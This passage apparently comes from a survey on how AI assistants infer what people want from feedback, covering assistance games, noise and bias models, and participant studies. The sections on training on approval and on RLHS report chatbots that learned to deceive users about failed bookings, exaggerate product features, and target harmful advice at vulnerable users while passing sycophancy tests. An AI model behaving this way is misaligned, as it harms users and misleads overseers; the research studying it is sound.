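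The argument works only if the imagined assistant sometimes makes mistakes. A literal assistant that never made mistakes would build the tall shape whatever the person did, so neither placement would be better and the choice between them would convey no information. The real person also has to be fairly reliable. By the paper's formulas, a person with a β of 5 raises the pedagogic assistant's belief in "wide" from 25% to 86%, but a person with a β of 1 raises it only to 40%, no higher than the literal assistant's maximum.

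Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that this single round of mutual reasoning gives the best possible result in what they call *action-separable* games, which meet two conditions. First, the pedagogic person's best moves for each goal must differ from their best moves for every other goal. Second, the pair must still be able to earn as much while signalling the goal as if the assistant had known it all along. The person's first move then reveals the goal, and the pair earns the full reward, which no strategy could exceed. Checking the conditions takes a number of steps proportional to the number of goals times the number of moves each player has, far fewer than solving a full assistance game usually requires.

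Much ordinary feedback doesn't meet these conditions. A user with two buttons and three possible wishes can't give each wish its own button. A user who deletes a tolerable paragraph to make a point loses the paragraph, so sending the signal leaves them worse off. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave for later work the case of signals that only narrow down the possibilities, and they tested their method by calculation, without participants.

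### Which assumption is the riskier mistake

An assistant often can't know whether its user is teaching. Milli and Dragan proved that wrongly assuming a pedagogic person is never less harmful than wrongly assuming a literal one. Writing U(person, assistant) for the payoff they share, they showed that

U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic)

Each step follows from a definition. With a pedagogic person, the pedagogic assistant does at least as well as the literal one, because it is defined as the best response to such a person. With a literal assistant, a pedagogic person does at least as well as a literal one, because they choose their behaviour to teach that assistant. With a literal person, the literal assistant does at least as well as the pedagogic one, because it is the best response to a literal person. The result holds in every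 game with a shared payoff. The person doesn't have to be an ideal teacher, as long as their teaching doesn't lead to a worse outcome than literal behaviour would.

The blocks give an example. The table shows the average reward when the person wants the wide shape 25% of the time and the assistant knows this:

| | Literal assistant | Pedagogic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Literal person | 1.5 | 1.25 |
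| Pedagogic person | 1.5 | 2 |

The pedagogic assistant scores lower with literal people because half of those who want the tall shape start at the side, and the assistant infers that they want the wide one.

Milli and Dragan then analysed data from an earlier experiment with 60 people recruited online. Participants moved through a grid with tiles in three colours towards a goal worth 10 points. Each colour was either safe or took away 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. One group was paid two cents per point. The other group was told that another person would learn from their route, and that they would also be paid for the points that person earned. The second group more often visited several safe colours or looped over safe tiles.

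The researchers tested both kinds of assistant on the recorded routes. As the theory predicts, the pedagogic assistant identified the reward function less often from literal people than the literal assistant did from people who were teaching. But the pedagogic assistant also did slightly worse than the literal one with people who were teaching, though the difference was within the margin of error. It had done better than the literal one with simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model exactly, so real teachers must have behaved differently from the model.

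Part of the reason is that not everyone asked to teach did so. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the people asked to teach, while the literal model was the better fit for 90% of the other group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the pedagogic assistant's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, and the literal assistant's hardly changed. That drop is too small to explain the result, because the pedagogic assistant would still have been more accurate. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also departed from the model in ways the researchers could not identify, and that the literal assistant was more robust to these departures too.

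Giving the pedagogic assistant a more accurate model of its teachers did not help. Milli and Dragan show with an example that a model can predict people's actions better and still lead to worse conclusions about their wishes. In everyday terms, suppose three users want short reports and six want detailed ones, but the assistant assumes the two preferences are equally likely. One of the three and two of the six leave a draft unchanged. An assistant that knows the correct rate, one-third in each group, learns nothing from an unchanged draft and still puts the probability that the user wants detail at 50%. An assistant that has the right rate for users who want short reports, but wrongly believes that two-thirds of those who want detail leave drafts unchanged, puts it at 67%. This is correct, since two of the three users who leave the draft unchanged want detail. The error in the rate offsets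 the error in the initial odds.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pedagogic assistant is more responsive to what people do, whether or not its model of them is accurate. In the blocks example, the literal assistant scores 1.5 by always building the tall shape. The pedagogic assistant sometimes builds the wrong shape for a literal person, but the person can still get either shape by choosing where to start. If they get a wide shape by mistake, they can learn to start on top next time. With the literal assistant, a person who wants a wide shape can't get one unless the assistant changes its initial belief.

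This argument is a good one when people use an assistant repeatedly, because Milli and Dragan's ranking is based on people whose behaviour is fixed. Their participants never saw how either assistant interpreted a route, so they could not adapt to it. But Lazarski and Fernández Fisac offer no data showing that people adapt. Milli and Dragan suspect that simpler assistants may be easier to teach. If so, the literal assistant's predictability could matter more than the pedagogic assistant's responsiveness.

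### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

The pedagogic assistant has to know how its user reasons. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask whether a person and an assistant could instead learn to work together through practice. In each of T rounds, the person has a wish and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the wish, and responds. Both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. The person's action may be useful in itself, or it may only be a signal, like pressing a button.

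The paper measures success by *assistance regret*:

Regret(T) = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward earned)

The person's policy assigns an action to each wish, and the assistant's policy assigns a response to each action. The best pair of policies is the one that would have earned the highest total over the wishes that actually came up. The factor α, which is at most 1, sets what fraction of that total the players have to match.

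Finding the best pair is hard because even ten wishes, five actions and five responses allow about 30 billion pairs. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give methods that run in reasonable time and whose average regret goes to zero for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. If the best pair would have averaged 0.9 per round, the players are guaranteed to average at least about 0.57 in the long run.

They also proved that no efficient method can guarantee a higher fraction at a practical rate unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. The proof uses games in which the person's action is purely a signal. Suppose a remote control has k buttons, and each possible response satisfies some of the user's wishes. The players then have to choose k responses that together satisfy as many wishes as possible. This is the *maximum coverage* problem, for which earlier work had shown that guaranteeing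 more than 63% of the best result is NP-hard. A simple method reaches 63% by repeatedly adding the response that satisfies the most new wishes. Each addition closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best result, so after k additions the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of that result, which is always below 1/e, or about 37%. The hardness result concerns the worst case in large games, and a computer can still solve a game with three wishes and three buttons by trying everything.

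The players also have to coordinate without a shared plan. In the general method, the person works out good policies for both players but changes them rarely, and the assistant tracks which responses to each of the person's actions have recently earned the most. The assistant falls behind whenever the person changes policy, so total regret depends on how often the person changes and how fast the assistant adapts. Over T rounds, it grows like T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the players agree beforehand on a code that lets the person announce the assistant's new policy through a sequence of actions, the assistant doesn't have to find that policy by trial and error, and regret grows only like √T. No method can improve on that rate except in the logarithmic factors. If all the other factors were equal to 1, the average regret per round after 10,000 rounds would be about 0.1 without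 the code and 0.01 with it.

No real user would run the optimisation this method requires of them, although they could easily follow the advice to stay consistent while the assistant catches up. A larger limitation for the study of feedback is that the assistant observes the reward after every round, so the paper solves a problem of coordination and computation but not the problem of interpreting feedback. The smart speaker had to work out whether a whistle meant approval, whereas this assistant receives a correct score for each response and only has to learn which response suits which action. A coding assistant might get something like this score from automatic tests. An assistant that has only a thumbs-up or a terse reply would first have to turn it into a reward, which again requires all the assumptions about noise, knowledge and intent.

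### When wishes change

The film subscriber's choices changed as they found out what they liked. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies an assistant that helps such a person choose. It shows that a person who learns better alone does not necessarily do better with the assistant. Suppose someone returns to a restaurant after a good meal and goes elsewhere after a bad one. Alone, they will keep leaving good restaurants after a single bad meal. But each choice shows how the last meal went, so an assistant that makes the bookings can count the good and bad meals at each restaurant and settle on the best one.

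Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' guarantees also hold when the person's wish changes every round, because the person signals it each time. But the sequence of wishes must be fixed before the game begins. If wishes can depend on what the players have done, the worst case is much worse.

Suppose a person has three possible wishes and two buttons to convey them, and the assistant earns 1 for guessing the wish and 0 otherwise. In each round, an opponent picks the wish, knowing the players' strategies but not their random choices. To convey a wish more than half the time, the players need a button that the assistant reads as that wish more than half the time. Each button can do this for only one wish, so the opponent can always pick a wish that the players convey at most half the time. One of the wishes must come up in at most a third of the rounds, so a fixed code that gave the buttons to the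 other two would have earned at least 2/3 per round. The players therefore earn on average at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 less per round than the best fixed code, however long they practise. If there is always one more wish than there are buttons, this guaranteed loss rises towards 1/2 as the number of buttons grows.

This bound measures loss against the full reward of the best code. Measured against 63% of that reward, the same argument guarantees a lasting loss only if there are at least five wishes. Users' wishes also aren't chosen to defeat their assistant, so the result rules out a universal guarantee but doesn't imply that an assistant can't help ordinary users.

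A harder problem arises when the assistant can influence what the person wants. Suppose a user values a month of long articles at 6 and a month of short videos at 4, but after one month of videos would value videos at 9 and articles at 2. Recommending only articles for a year has a total value of 12 × 6 = 72. Recommending only videos has a total value of 4 + 11 × 9 = 103 if each month counts according to the user's taste at the time, but only 12 × 4 = 48 by the user's original taste.

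An assistant that maximises satisfaction as it goes along would therefore change the user's taste, even if the user would have objected at the start. Holding to the original taste prevents this, but it also means ignoring someone who has come to love opera and is glad of it. The standard assistance game cannot settle which taste to use, because it has a single, fixed reward function. The user's choices would not settle it either, because the user would keep choosing videos whether a month of watching them had created a new taste or revealed an existing one.

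## Simulated people: what a wrong assumption costs

The proofs mostly concern worst cases or unlimited feedback, so they don't show how much an ordinary mistake about a user matters after five or ten pieces of feedback. To measure this, researchers replace the person with a program. They give the program a reward function and a flaw, such as short-sightedness, and have it produce feedback. An assistant then learns from that feedback using a feedback model that may or may not include the flaw. Because the researchers chose the reward function, they can measure how far the assistant's estimate is from it, or how much reward the assistant loses by acting on that estimate.

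*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) used simulated people rather than real participants for two reasons. Researchers can't assign a bias to a real person, since everyone already has a mixture of them. They also can't independently find out what a participant really wants. They could ask, but to interpret the answers they would need assumptions about the biases they were studying.

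Simulations help researchers isolate causes, because they can change one assumption and keep everything else the same. Simulations can't show how common or how strong a flaw is in real people. A method that works on a simulated person may fail on a real person who makes different mistakes. Most of the simulated people in the earlier studies have tasks no more complicated than crossing a small grid.

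### The cost of a wrong β

Ghosal and colleagues used a ten-by-ten grid with squares in four colours, each worth a different amount to step on. The assistant considered 1,000 possible reward functions and received five pieces of feedback of one kind, which could be demonstrations of a path, comparisons between two paths, or stops, in which the person halts the assistant partway. One assistant assumed β was 1. Another first estimated β from practice feedback on four reward functions it already knew. A third knew the true β.

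The estimates were off by only about 0.05 on average for each kind of feedback, and the assistant that used them did about as well as the one that knew the true values. The assistant that assumed β was 1 did much worse when the person was noisier than that, but lost little when the person was more reliable. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise designers who can't measure β to guess low. They also proved that if a person never errs, the true reward function remains among the best explanations of their choices whatever β the assistant assumes. A high guess makes the assistant treat the person's mistakes as strong evidence of what they want, so a low guess is safer even though the assistant becomes confident more slowly.

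Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people whose choices were systematically biased as well as noisy. They measured regret on a scale where 0 is the best possible behaviour and 1 is no better than moving at random. In one test, the person was short-sighted and also judged a path largely by its best moment. An assistant that learned from this person's demonstrations and assumed β = 1 had a regret of 0.37. Fitting β reduced this to 0.11. An exact model of both biases reduced it to 0.05, but the difference between 0.11 and 0.05 was well within the margin of error.

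Fitting β did not always help. It clearly improved learning from short-sighted people's comparisons but made no significant difference to learning from their stops. It also failed with demonstrations from optimists, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes. The β that best fitted an optimist pursuing one reward function often fitted the same optimist poorly when the reward function changed, and no Boltzmann model fitted the strongest optimists well.

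### When comparisons tell more than demonstrations

Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were more informative than comparisons only when people were fairly reliable, although a person giving a demonstration picks from every possible path instead of just two. At low values of β, comparisons were more informative, even when β was the same for both kinds of feedback.

Suppose a user wants a letter to be either short, long, formal or casual, and the assistant considers these four wishes equally likely. A draft that fits the wish is worth 2, its opposite is worth −2, and anything else is worth 0. The assistant can ask the user to choose between a short draft and a long one, or to write the letter themselves. A user who writes the letter might produce any of the four kinds or any of twenty unremarkable versions worth 0.

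If β is 5, the user almost always writes the letter they want, and this demonstration gives the assistant about 2 bits of information. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. The comparison gives about 0.5 bits, since half the possible users don't care about length. If β is 0.25, the user writes an unremarkable letter about 82% of the time, and the demonstration gives 0.015 bits. The comparison gives 0.08 bits, because it leaves out the options that reveal nothing.

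An assistant that chooses its own questions therefore needs β both to decide what to ask and to interpret the answer. In one simulation, where the person had a β of 10 for comparisons and 0.1 for demonstrations, using the correct values to decide what to ask mattered a great deal. A low guess is less safe when the assistant chooses the questions, because it may not ask for the kind of feedback the person is best at giving.

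Ghosal and colleagues checked these results with seven participants, who had unlimited time for comparisons but had to give demonstrations by steering across a slippery grid at six moves per second. Fitting β gave significantly better results than assuming β = 1 for demonstrations and when the assistant chose its own questions. It made no significant difference for comparisons, where participants made few mistakes. To fit β, the researchers told participants which reward function to pursue, and they acknowledge that estimating β without such practice tasks is an open problem.

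### Errors that reveal more than perfect behaviour

Chan and colleagues simulated biased people by changing how they plan. A perfect planner adds an action's immediate reward to the discounted value of what may follow, weighted by probability, and picks the action with the highest total. Discounting the future more heavily produces a short-sighted person, and inflating the probability of good outcomes produces an optimist. The researchers tested eight such changes, including Boltzmann noise, in small random environments with 64 possible reward functions, and gave the assistant an exact model of the person each time.

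At some strength, seven of the eight changes let the assistant infer the reward function better than it could from a perfectly rational person. The exception was a bias based on prospect theory, which changes how people perceive gains and losses.

People's mistakes can help an assistant learn what they want, because rational people with different wishes often behave alike. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whichever reward function they had. The assistant typically gave the true one a probability of about 25%, the same as guessing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and the probability given to the true reward function typically rose to about 50%. Chan and colleagues also proved that in some environments perfectly rational behaviour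 reveals nothing about the reward function, while Boltzmann-rational behaviour can identify it completely. Noisy comparisons can show how strong a preference is for the same reason.

This advantage depends on the assistant knowing the person's bias. When the assistant treated people with other biases as Boltzmann-rational with a β of 10, it often did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. In one grid, a short-sighted person walked to a small reward nearby because they could not see a larger one further away. The assistant concluded that the small reward was worth nearly as much as the large one. The high β probably caused some of the harm, since Ghosal and colleagues later found that fitting β reduces the harm from several biases.

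An approximate model of a person's bias often did better than the Boltzmann assumption, either when the type of bias was known but not its strength, or when one form of short-sightedness was mistaken for another. But Chan and colleagues acknowledge that learning more from an irrational person than from a rational one requires a precise model. They suggest that people could even be trained to act short-sightedly when giving demonstrations. In their driving example, this would mean teaching people to drive off the road, which would be safer in a simulator than in a real car.

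### Options the person never considered

An assistant can also be wrong about which options the person had in mind. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who notices only the expensive peanuts in the flashy packet and buys them. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging and paying more for fewer peanuts.

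In the simulations, a person showed the assistant a route across a grid that contained lava. The person always picked the best route they had thought of, but the assistant assumed they had chosen from a different set of routes. Reaching the goal was worth 2. The table gives the average regret compared with an assistant that knew which routes the person had considered, so a negative number means the wrong assumption happened to help.

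| Routes the assistant assumed | Had the person thought of the best route? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Some missing | Yes | 0.04 |
| Some added | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing and some added | Yes | −0.001 |
| Some added | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing and some added | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row because most mistakes did not change the assistant's plan. The top two rows mirror each other because swapping the options the person had with the ones the assistant assumed turns a harmful mistake into an equally helpful one. Freedman and colleagues proved that such mistakes cancel out on average if both directions are equally likely and the person would make the same choice from either set.

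The bottom row includes one case with a regret of 24.7. In this case, the assistant can learn the opposite of the truth, because the person's choice can be the best option they knew of but the worst of those the assistant assumes they considered. Suppose report templates come in four lengths (short, medium, long and very long), but a user knows only of the long and very long ones and picks the long one. For someone who wants brevity, the four lengths from short to very long are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0, and for someone who wants detail the values are reversed. With even odds at the start and β = 1, an assistant that knows which templates the user had in mind calculates a 27% probability that they want detail. That probability rises to 73% if the assistant assumes the user considered all four templates, and to 88% if it assumes they considered only the short, medium and long ones.

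Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should assume too many options rather than too few. In this example, that reduces the error but still leads the assistant to the wrong conclusion. The fourth row of the table shows the same problem, since assuming extra options does harm when the person doesn't know about the best one. It would work better to ask the user which templates they know, and Freedman and colleagues also propose checking with the person. They drew most of the options at random, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. In a more realistic test, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and an assistant that didn't account for this did worse by 0.67.

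### Learning the flaws from data

If nobody knows a person's flaws, an assistant might learn them from behaviour. Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate how a simulated person plans, using 8,000 demonstrations on grids. They tested a perfect planner, five biased planners and a noisier version of each of the six. Some of the biased planners overvalued immediate rewards, as procrastinators do, and others were overconfident or underconfident about where a move would take them. The table shows how much of the available reward an assistant obtained by acting on what it had inferred.

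| How the assistant modelled the person | People without noise | Noisy people | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on perfect behaviour | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network trained on Boltzmann behaviour | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network that learned from the person, with the rewards known for 7,000 demonstrations | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network that learned from the person, starting from perfect behaviour | 87% | 86% | 86% |
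| Exact calculation that assumed nearly perfect behaviour | 96% | 48% | 72% |

On average, learning did better than both standard assumptions. But without known rewards or a start from perfect behaviour, the network obtained only about 3% of the available reward, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result.

Shah and colleagues were still disappointed because, for people without noise, the exact calculation did better than any network, even though it ignored the people's biases. But the exact calculation was much worse with noisy people, so the results in the table support learning more strongly than Shah and colleagues argued.

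The biases may have mattered so little because of how Shah and colleagues measured success. They suggest that if the person eventually reaches the best square, an assistant that assumes perfect behaviour can still work out which square that is. Chan and colleagues instead measured whether the assistant had identified the whole reward function, which is a harder test because an assistant can be wrong about most squares and still go to the right one.

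### A separate β for every judgment

These four studies appeared between 2019 and 2022. More recent work applies the same ideas to language models. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give every judgment its own β. A language model reads the question, the two answers and the annotator's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The formula is

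β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

where θ is the point at which β falls to one half and k sets how sharply it falls. In the larger of their two experiments, k was 30 and θ was 0.4. A judgment with a 30% chance of bias therefore received a β of 0.95, and one with a 50% chance received 0.05. The reward model then learned from all the judgments under the Bradley–Terry model, but the ones with a low β had very little influence.

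The researchers tested this on questions that psychologists and others designed to provoke biased answers. In one famous example, people read about Linda, a philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The larger dataset had about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. For each question, the researchers created three judgments favouring the biased answer and one favouring the correct answer.

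No constant β can correct for this, because changing it only rescales the rewards, and the biased answer still wins three times out of four. If the judgments have separate β values, the correct answer scores higher as long as the β of the judgment favoring it is more than three times the β of each biased judgment.

Before this training, their language model answered 42% of test questions correctly. Training with a constant β reduced that to about 2%, while Horter and colleagues' method raised it to 68%. Their method reached 83% when correct and biased judgments were equally common, and still reached 54% when there were five biased judgments for every correct one. On a smaller dataset, they also tried setting β by how likely the question was to provoke bias, regardless of which answer the annotator chose. This worked no better than a constant β, because it also discounted the judgments of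 annotators who had not shown the bias.

The method depends on how well the model detects the bias. For the 21 biases that it detected more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a constant β. For the four that it detected less than 55% of the time, accuracy rose by at most one point. The researchers had used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the ones the detector usually got wrong, and reversed its answers for those. The biased judgments were artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on real annotators' mistakes.

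Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's explicitly stated preferences risks paternalism, but reply that they do so only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This is a good answer for the Linda problem, which has a correct solution. It is less convincing for a preference for rewards now over rewards later, which the paper also describes as a source of bias. Some people who take the smaller, earlier reward are making a mistake, but others need the money. If the detector treated both as biased, the assistant would largely ignore their feedback, and they would have no way of knowing. It would be safer to ask the person about a suspicious judgment before discounting it.

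### Training on simulated approval

So far the assistant could misread the feedback but not influence it. An assistant trained on approval can also learn to behave in ways that change what people approve of. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users.

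| Setting | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Supporting a harmful wish | To encourage it |
| Booking with a faulty tool | Not mentioning the error | To claim success, or to discourage the booking |
| Advice about trying something harmful | A good experience after trying it | To play down the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

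The chatbot already had safety training and at first behaved acceptably in almost every case outside the advice setting. Harmful behaviour appeared in all four settings within a few rounds of training. In the booking setting, the user could not see that the tool had failed, which makes it a practical example of what Lang and colleagues proved about people who see only part of what happened.

Most real users would not reward a chatbot for encouraging a harmful habit, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only a small share of users who would. Those users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to give everyone else appropriate advice.

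Such a small minority is enough because a chatbot can gain approval by treating it differently. Suppose 98% of users approve only of good advice and 2% approve only of bad advice. A chatbot that treats everyone the same can please at most 98% of them, while one that can tell the two groups apart can please everyone by giving harmful advice only to the minority. A model has less opportunity to do this with paid annotators, because it usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer.

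Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about its success and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change in the harmful chatbots, and none at all when only 2% of users were vulnerable. Adding safety examples improved scores on these tests without solving the problem.

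The researchers built the vulnerability into the simulated users and describe the advice setting as unrealistic, so the experiments don't show how many real users would reward manipulation. They do show that a developer can't rely on the rarity of such users to prevent it. OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering GPT-4o update in 2025 suggests that the broader problem of training on approval also occurs outside simulations.

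### Feedback after the consequences

A user who learns that the flight was never booked would probably take back the thumbs-up. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested whether collecting feedback after the consequences are known helps. In the main experiment, a chatbot advised simulated shoppers on three products whose features only the chatbot could see. Buying a product without the feature the shopper needed scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

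A language model played the shopper and compared conversations with a chatbot. When it compared them immediately afterwards, training the chatbot on its choices raised satisfaction but made the purchases worse. For example, the chatbot learned to claim that televisions had a resolution they lacked. In the alternative method, the shopper gave feedback only after making a decision and learning from a simulation whether the product met their needs. Satisfaction and the quality of purchases then both rose.

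An immediate rating depends on what the shopper expects, and the chatbot can raise expectations by exaggerating. The simulated outcome depends on the product, not the chatbot's description of it. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation removes the incentive to exaggerate, as long as the chatbot's words can't influence the simulation's errors. Lang and colleagues address limited knowledge by modeling what the person believes, whereas Liang and colleagues give the person better information before asking for a judgment.

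Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with help from the two trained chatbots. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met their needs, and buyers could then return the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
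| Average score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The ratings before the outcome were almost identical, so a developer who looked only at them would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot.

Shopping is a favourable case because a buyer soon finds out whether a television has the right resolution. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method would need to be more elaborate where consequences take longer to appear. In Williams and colleagues' advice setting, for example, users rated the later part of the conversation after they had tried the harmful activity, and the chatbot learned to encourage the activity because their first experience was good. Feedback given after the pleasure but before the harm would train an assistant to do the same.

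## Studies with participants: how people actually give feedback

Only studies with participants can show whether people follow an assumed feedback model. Researchers can't directly observe what participants want, so in most of the studies below they assign a goal, such as driving a van to its destination or building a particular house, and treat it as the true reward function. This lets them measure errors, but people may behave differently when pursuing an assigned goal than when pursuing their own.

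### What "good" refers to

TAMER, a method that Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, lets a person train a robot with praise and blame. It treats each signal as a judgment of the action the robot has just taken. It uses these judgments to estimate how much the trainer values each action in each situation, then picks the action with the highest estimate. If people give feedback this way, the same action in the same situation should get about the same response every time.

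*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested that assumption by asking people recruited online to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. After every step, participants moved a slider between −50 (punishment) and 50 (praise and treats). In the first two rounds, some participants had a "bad" dog that walked straight through the green squares. Others had an "alright" dog that avoided the green squares but took a detour, or a "good" dog that took the best route. In the third round every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared how the three groups responded to its first step.

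| The dog's earlier behaviour | Mean response to the same step | Median response |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People praised the step if their dog had been bad before and punished it otherwise. The average responses for the "bad" and "alright" dogs were 28 points apart on a 100-point scale, slightly more than the typical spread of responses within a group.

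MacGlashan and colleagues argue that feedback resembles the *advantage* of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the total reward the learner can expect from situation s if it keeps behaving as it does now. Q(s, a) is the total it can expect if it first takes action a and then behaves as it does now. Suppose the route through the green squares earns a total reward of 0, the detour 6 and the best route 10. The detour's advantage, Q − V, is then 6 for a dog that always walks through the green squares, 0 for a dog that always takes the detour, and −4 for a dog that always takes the best route.

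The formula doesn't fit the data perfectly. It predicts a neutral response to a dog that keeps taking the detour, but participants responded to that dog the most harshly of the three (though not significantly more harshly than to the "good" dog). The researchers had programmed the dogs in advance, so participants in this group had just watched two rounds of their feedback make no difference. Some may have been punishing the dog for failing to learn.

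TAMER assumes that "good" means the action is valuable, while the advantage model assumes it means the action is better than what the learner usually does. Suppose a user praises a mediocre draft because the previous three were terrible. An assistant using TAMER's assumption will aim for more drafts like it, and will treat the user's later complaints about equally mediocre drafts as inconsistent. An assistant using the advantage model can treat the praise as encouragement to keep moving in the same direction. The advantage model can also explain why a user might stop praising good work once it has become routine. Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback over time, but those trainers may simply have been getting tired. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a survey, calls models like TAMER's *policy-independent* and models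 like the advantage model *policy-dependent*, where a policy is the learner's current way of behaving.

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm called COACH on the second assumption. COACH makes recent actions more likely after praise and less likely after blame, in proportion to the feedback, rather than storing a value for each action. It learned five behaviours on a small wheeled robot in under two minutes each, while TAMER learned only the three simplest.

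TAMER could even unlearn a behaviour because of praise. The researchers rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball, and then for driving forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once for this, and it drove off. Suppose the first burst of praise had set the value of staying at 10, and the value of driving was 5. TAMER treats a single reward of 1 as evidence that staying is worth about 1, so its estimate can fall below 5. Under COACH, any praise for staying makes staying more likely. The trainer in these robot tests was one of the researchers, who deliberately used the training strategies that COACH was designed for, so the dog experiment is better evidence about ordinary people.

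### Judging the outcome or the decision

Comparisons raise a similar problem when each option is a stretch of behaviour. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people prefer the clip in which the robot collects more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one that departs less from the best available behaviour. In the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1, the two models are

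Reward sum: P(1 chosen over 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward in clip 1 − reward in clip 2)))

Regret: P(1 chosen over 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1)))

If every action has a predictable result, the regret of a clip is

regret = V*(start) − (reward in the clip + V*(end))

where V*(s) is the most reward anyone could still collect from situation s.

Suppose a van is five moves from a destination worth 50, and each move costs 1, so V*(start) is 45. In one clip the van makes two moves towards the destination, and in the other it makes two moves away. Both clips have a reward of −2, so the reward-sum model predicts that people will choose each half the time. The first clip ends three moves from the destination, where V* is 47, so its regret is 45 − (−2 + 47) = 0. The second ends seven moves away, where V* is 43, so its regret is 4. The regret model predicts that people will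 choose the first clip 98% of the time.

The models can also favour opposite clips. In an example from the paper, one car is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the second car has lost any reward so far, so the reward-sum model favours the car that is about to crash.

To find out which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues taught participants a game in which a delivery van earns or loses money. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and there were small costs and bonuses along the way. Participants then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people. They scored each model by cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made, so a lower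 score means a better fit.

| Model | Cross-entropy | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Reward sum | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column converts each score back into a probability. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices well. A separate test supports the idea behind regret more directly. Among pairs with the same difference in reward, people still tended to choose the clip that left the van in a better position.

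With small sets of choices, a learner that assumed choices reflect regret found near-optimal behaviour more often than one that assumed they reflect reward sums, but with large sets both always found it. Knox and colleagues had collected extra comparisons purely to improve the reward-sum learner's results, and without them it did worse than a van that moved at random.

It needed that help because comparisons of equally long clips don't determine the zero point of the reward. If the reward for every move were 2 higher, the reward-sum model would predict exactly the same choices. But each move would then have a reward of 1 instead of -1, and the best plan would be to drive around forever. Knox and colleagues proved that regret doesn't have this problem, because such a change alters which moves are best and therefore which clips people should choose.

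*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people choose by regret but the learner assumes they choose by total reward. The score it learns for each action, which it treats as a reward, then measures how far that action falls short of the best one. An assistant can still act well on these scores in the situation where it learned them, because the best action has the highest score. The distinction matters little for a chatbot reward model that compares single answers, but it matters more for an assistant that works through many steps, where a user might approve of a sensible plan that turned out badly.

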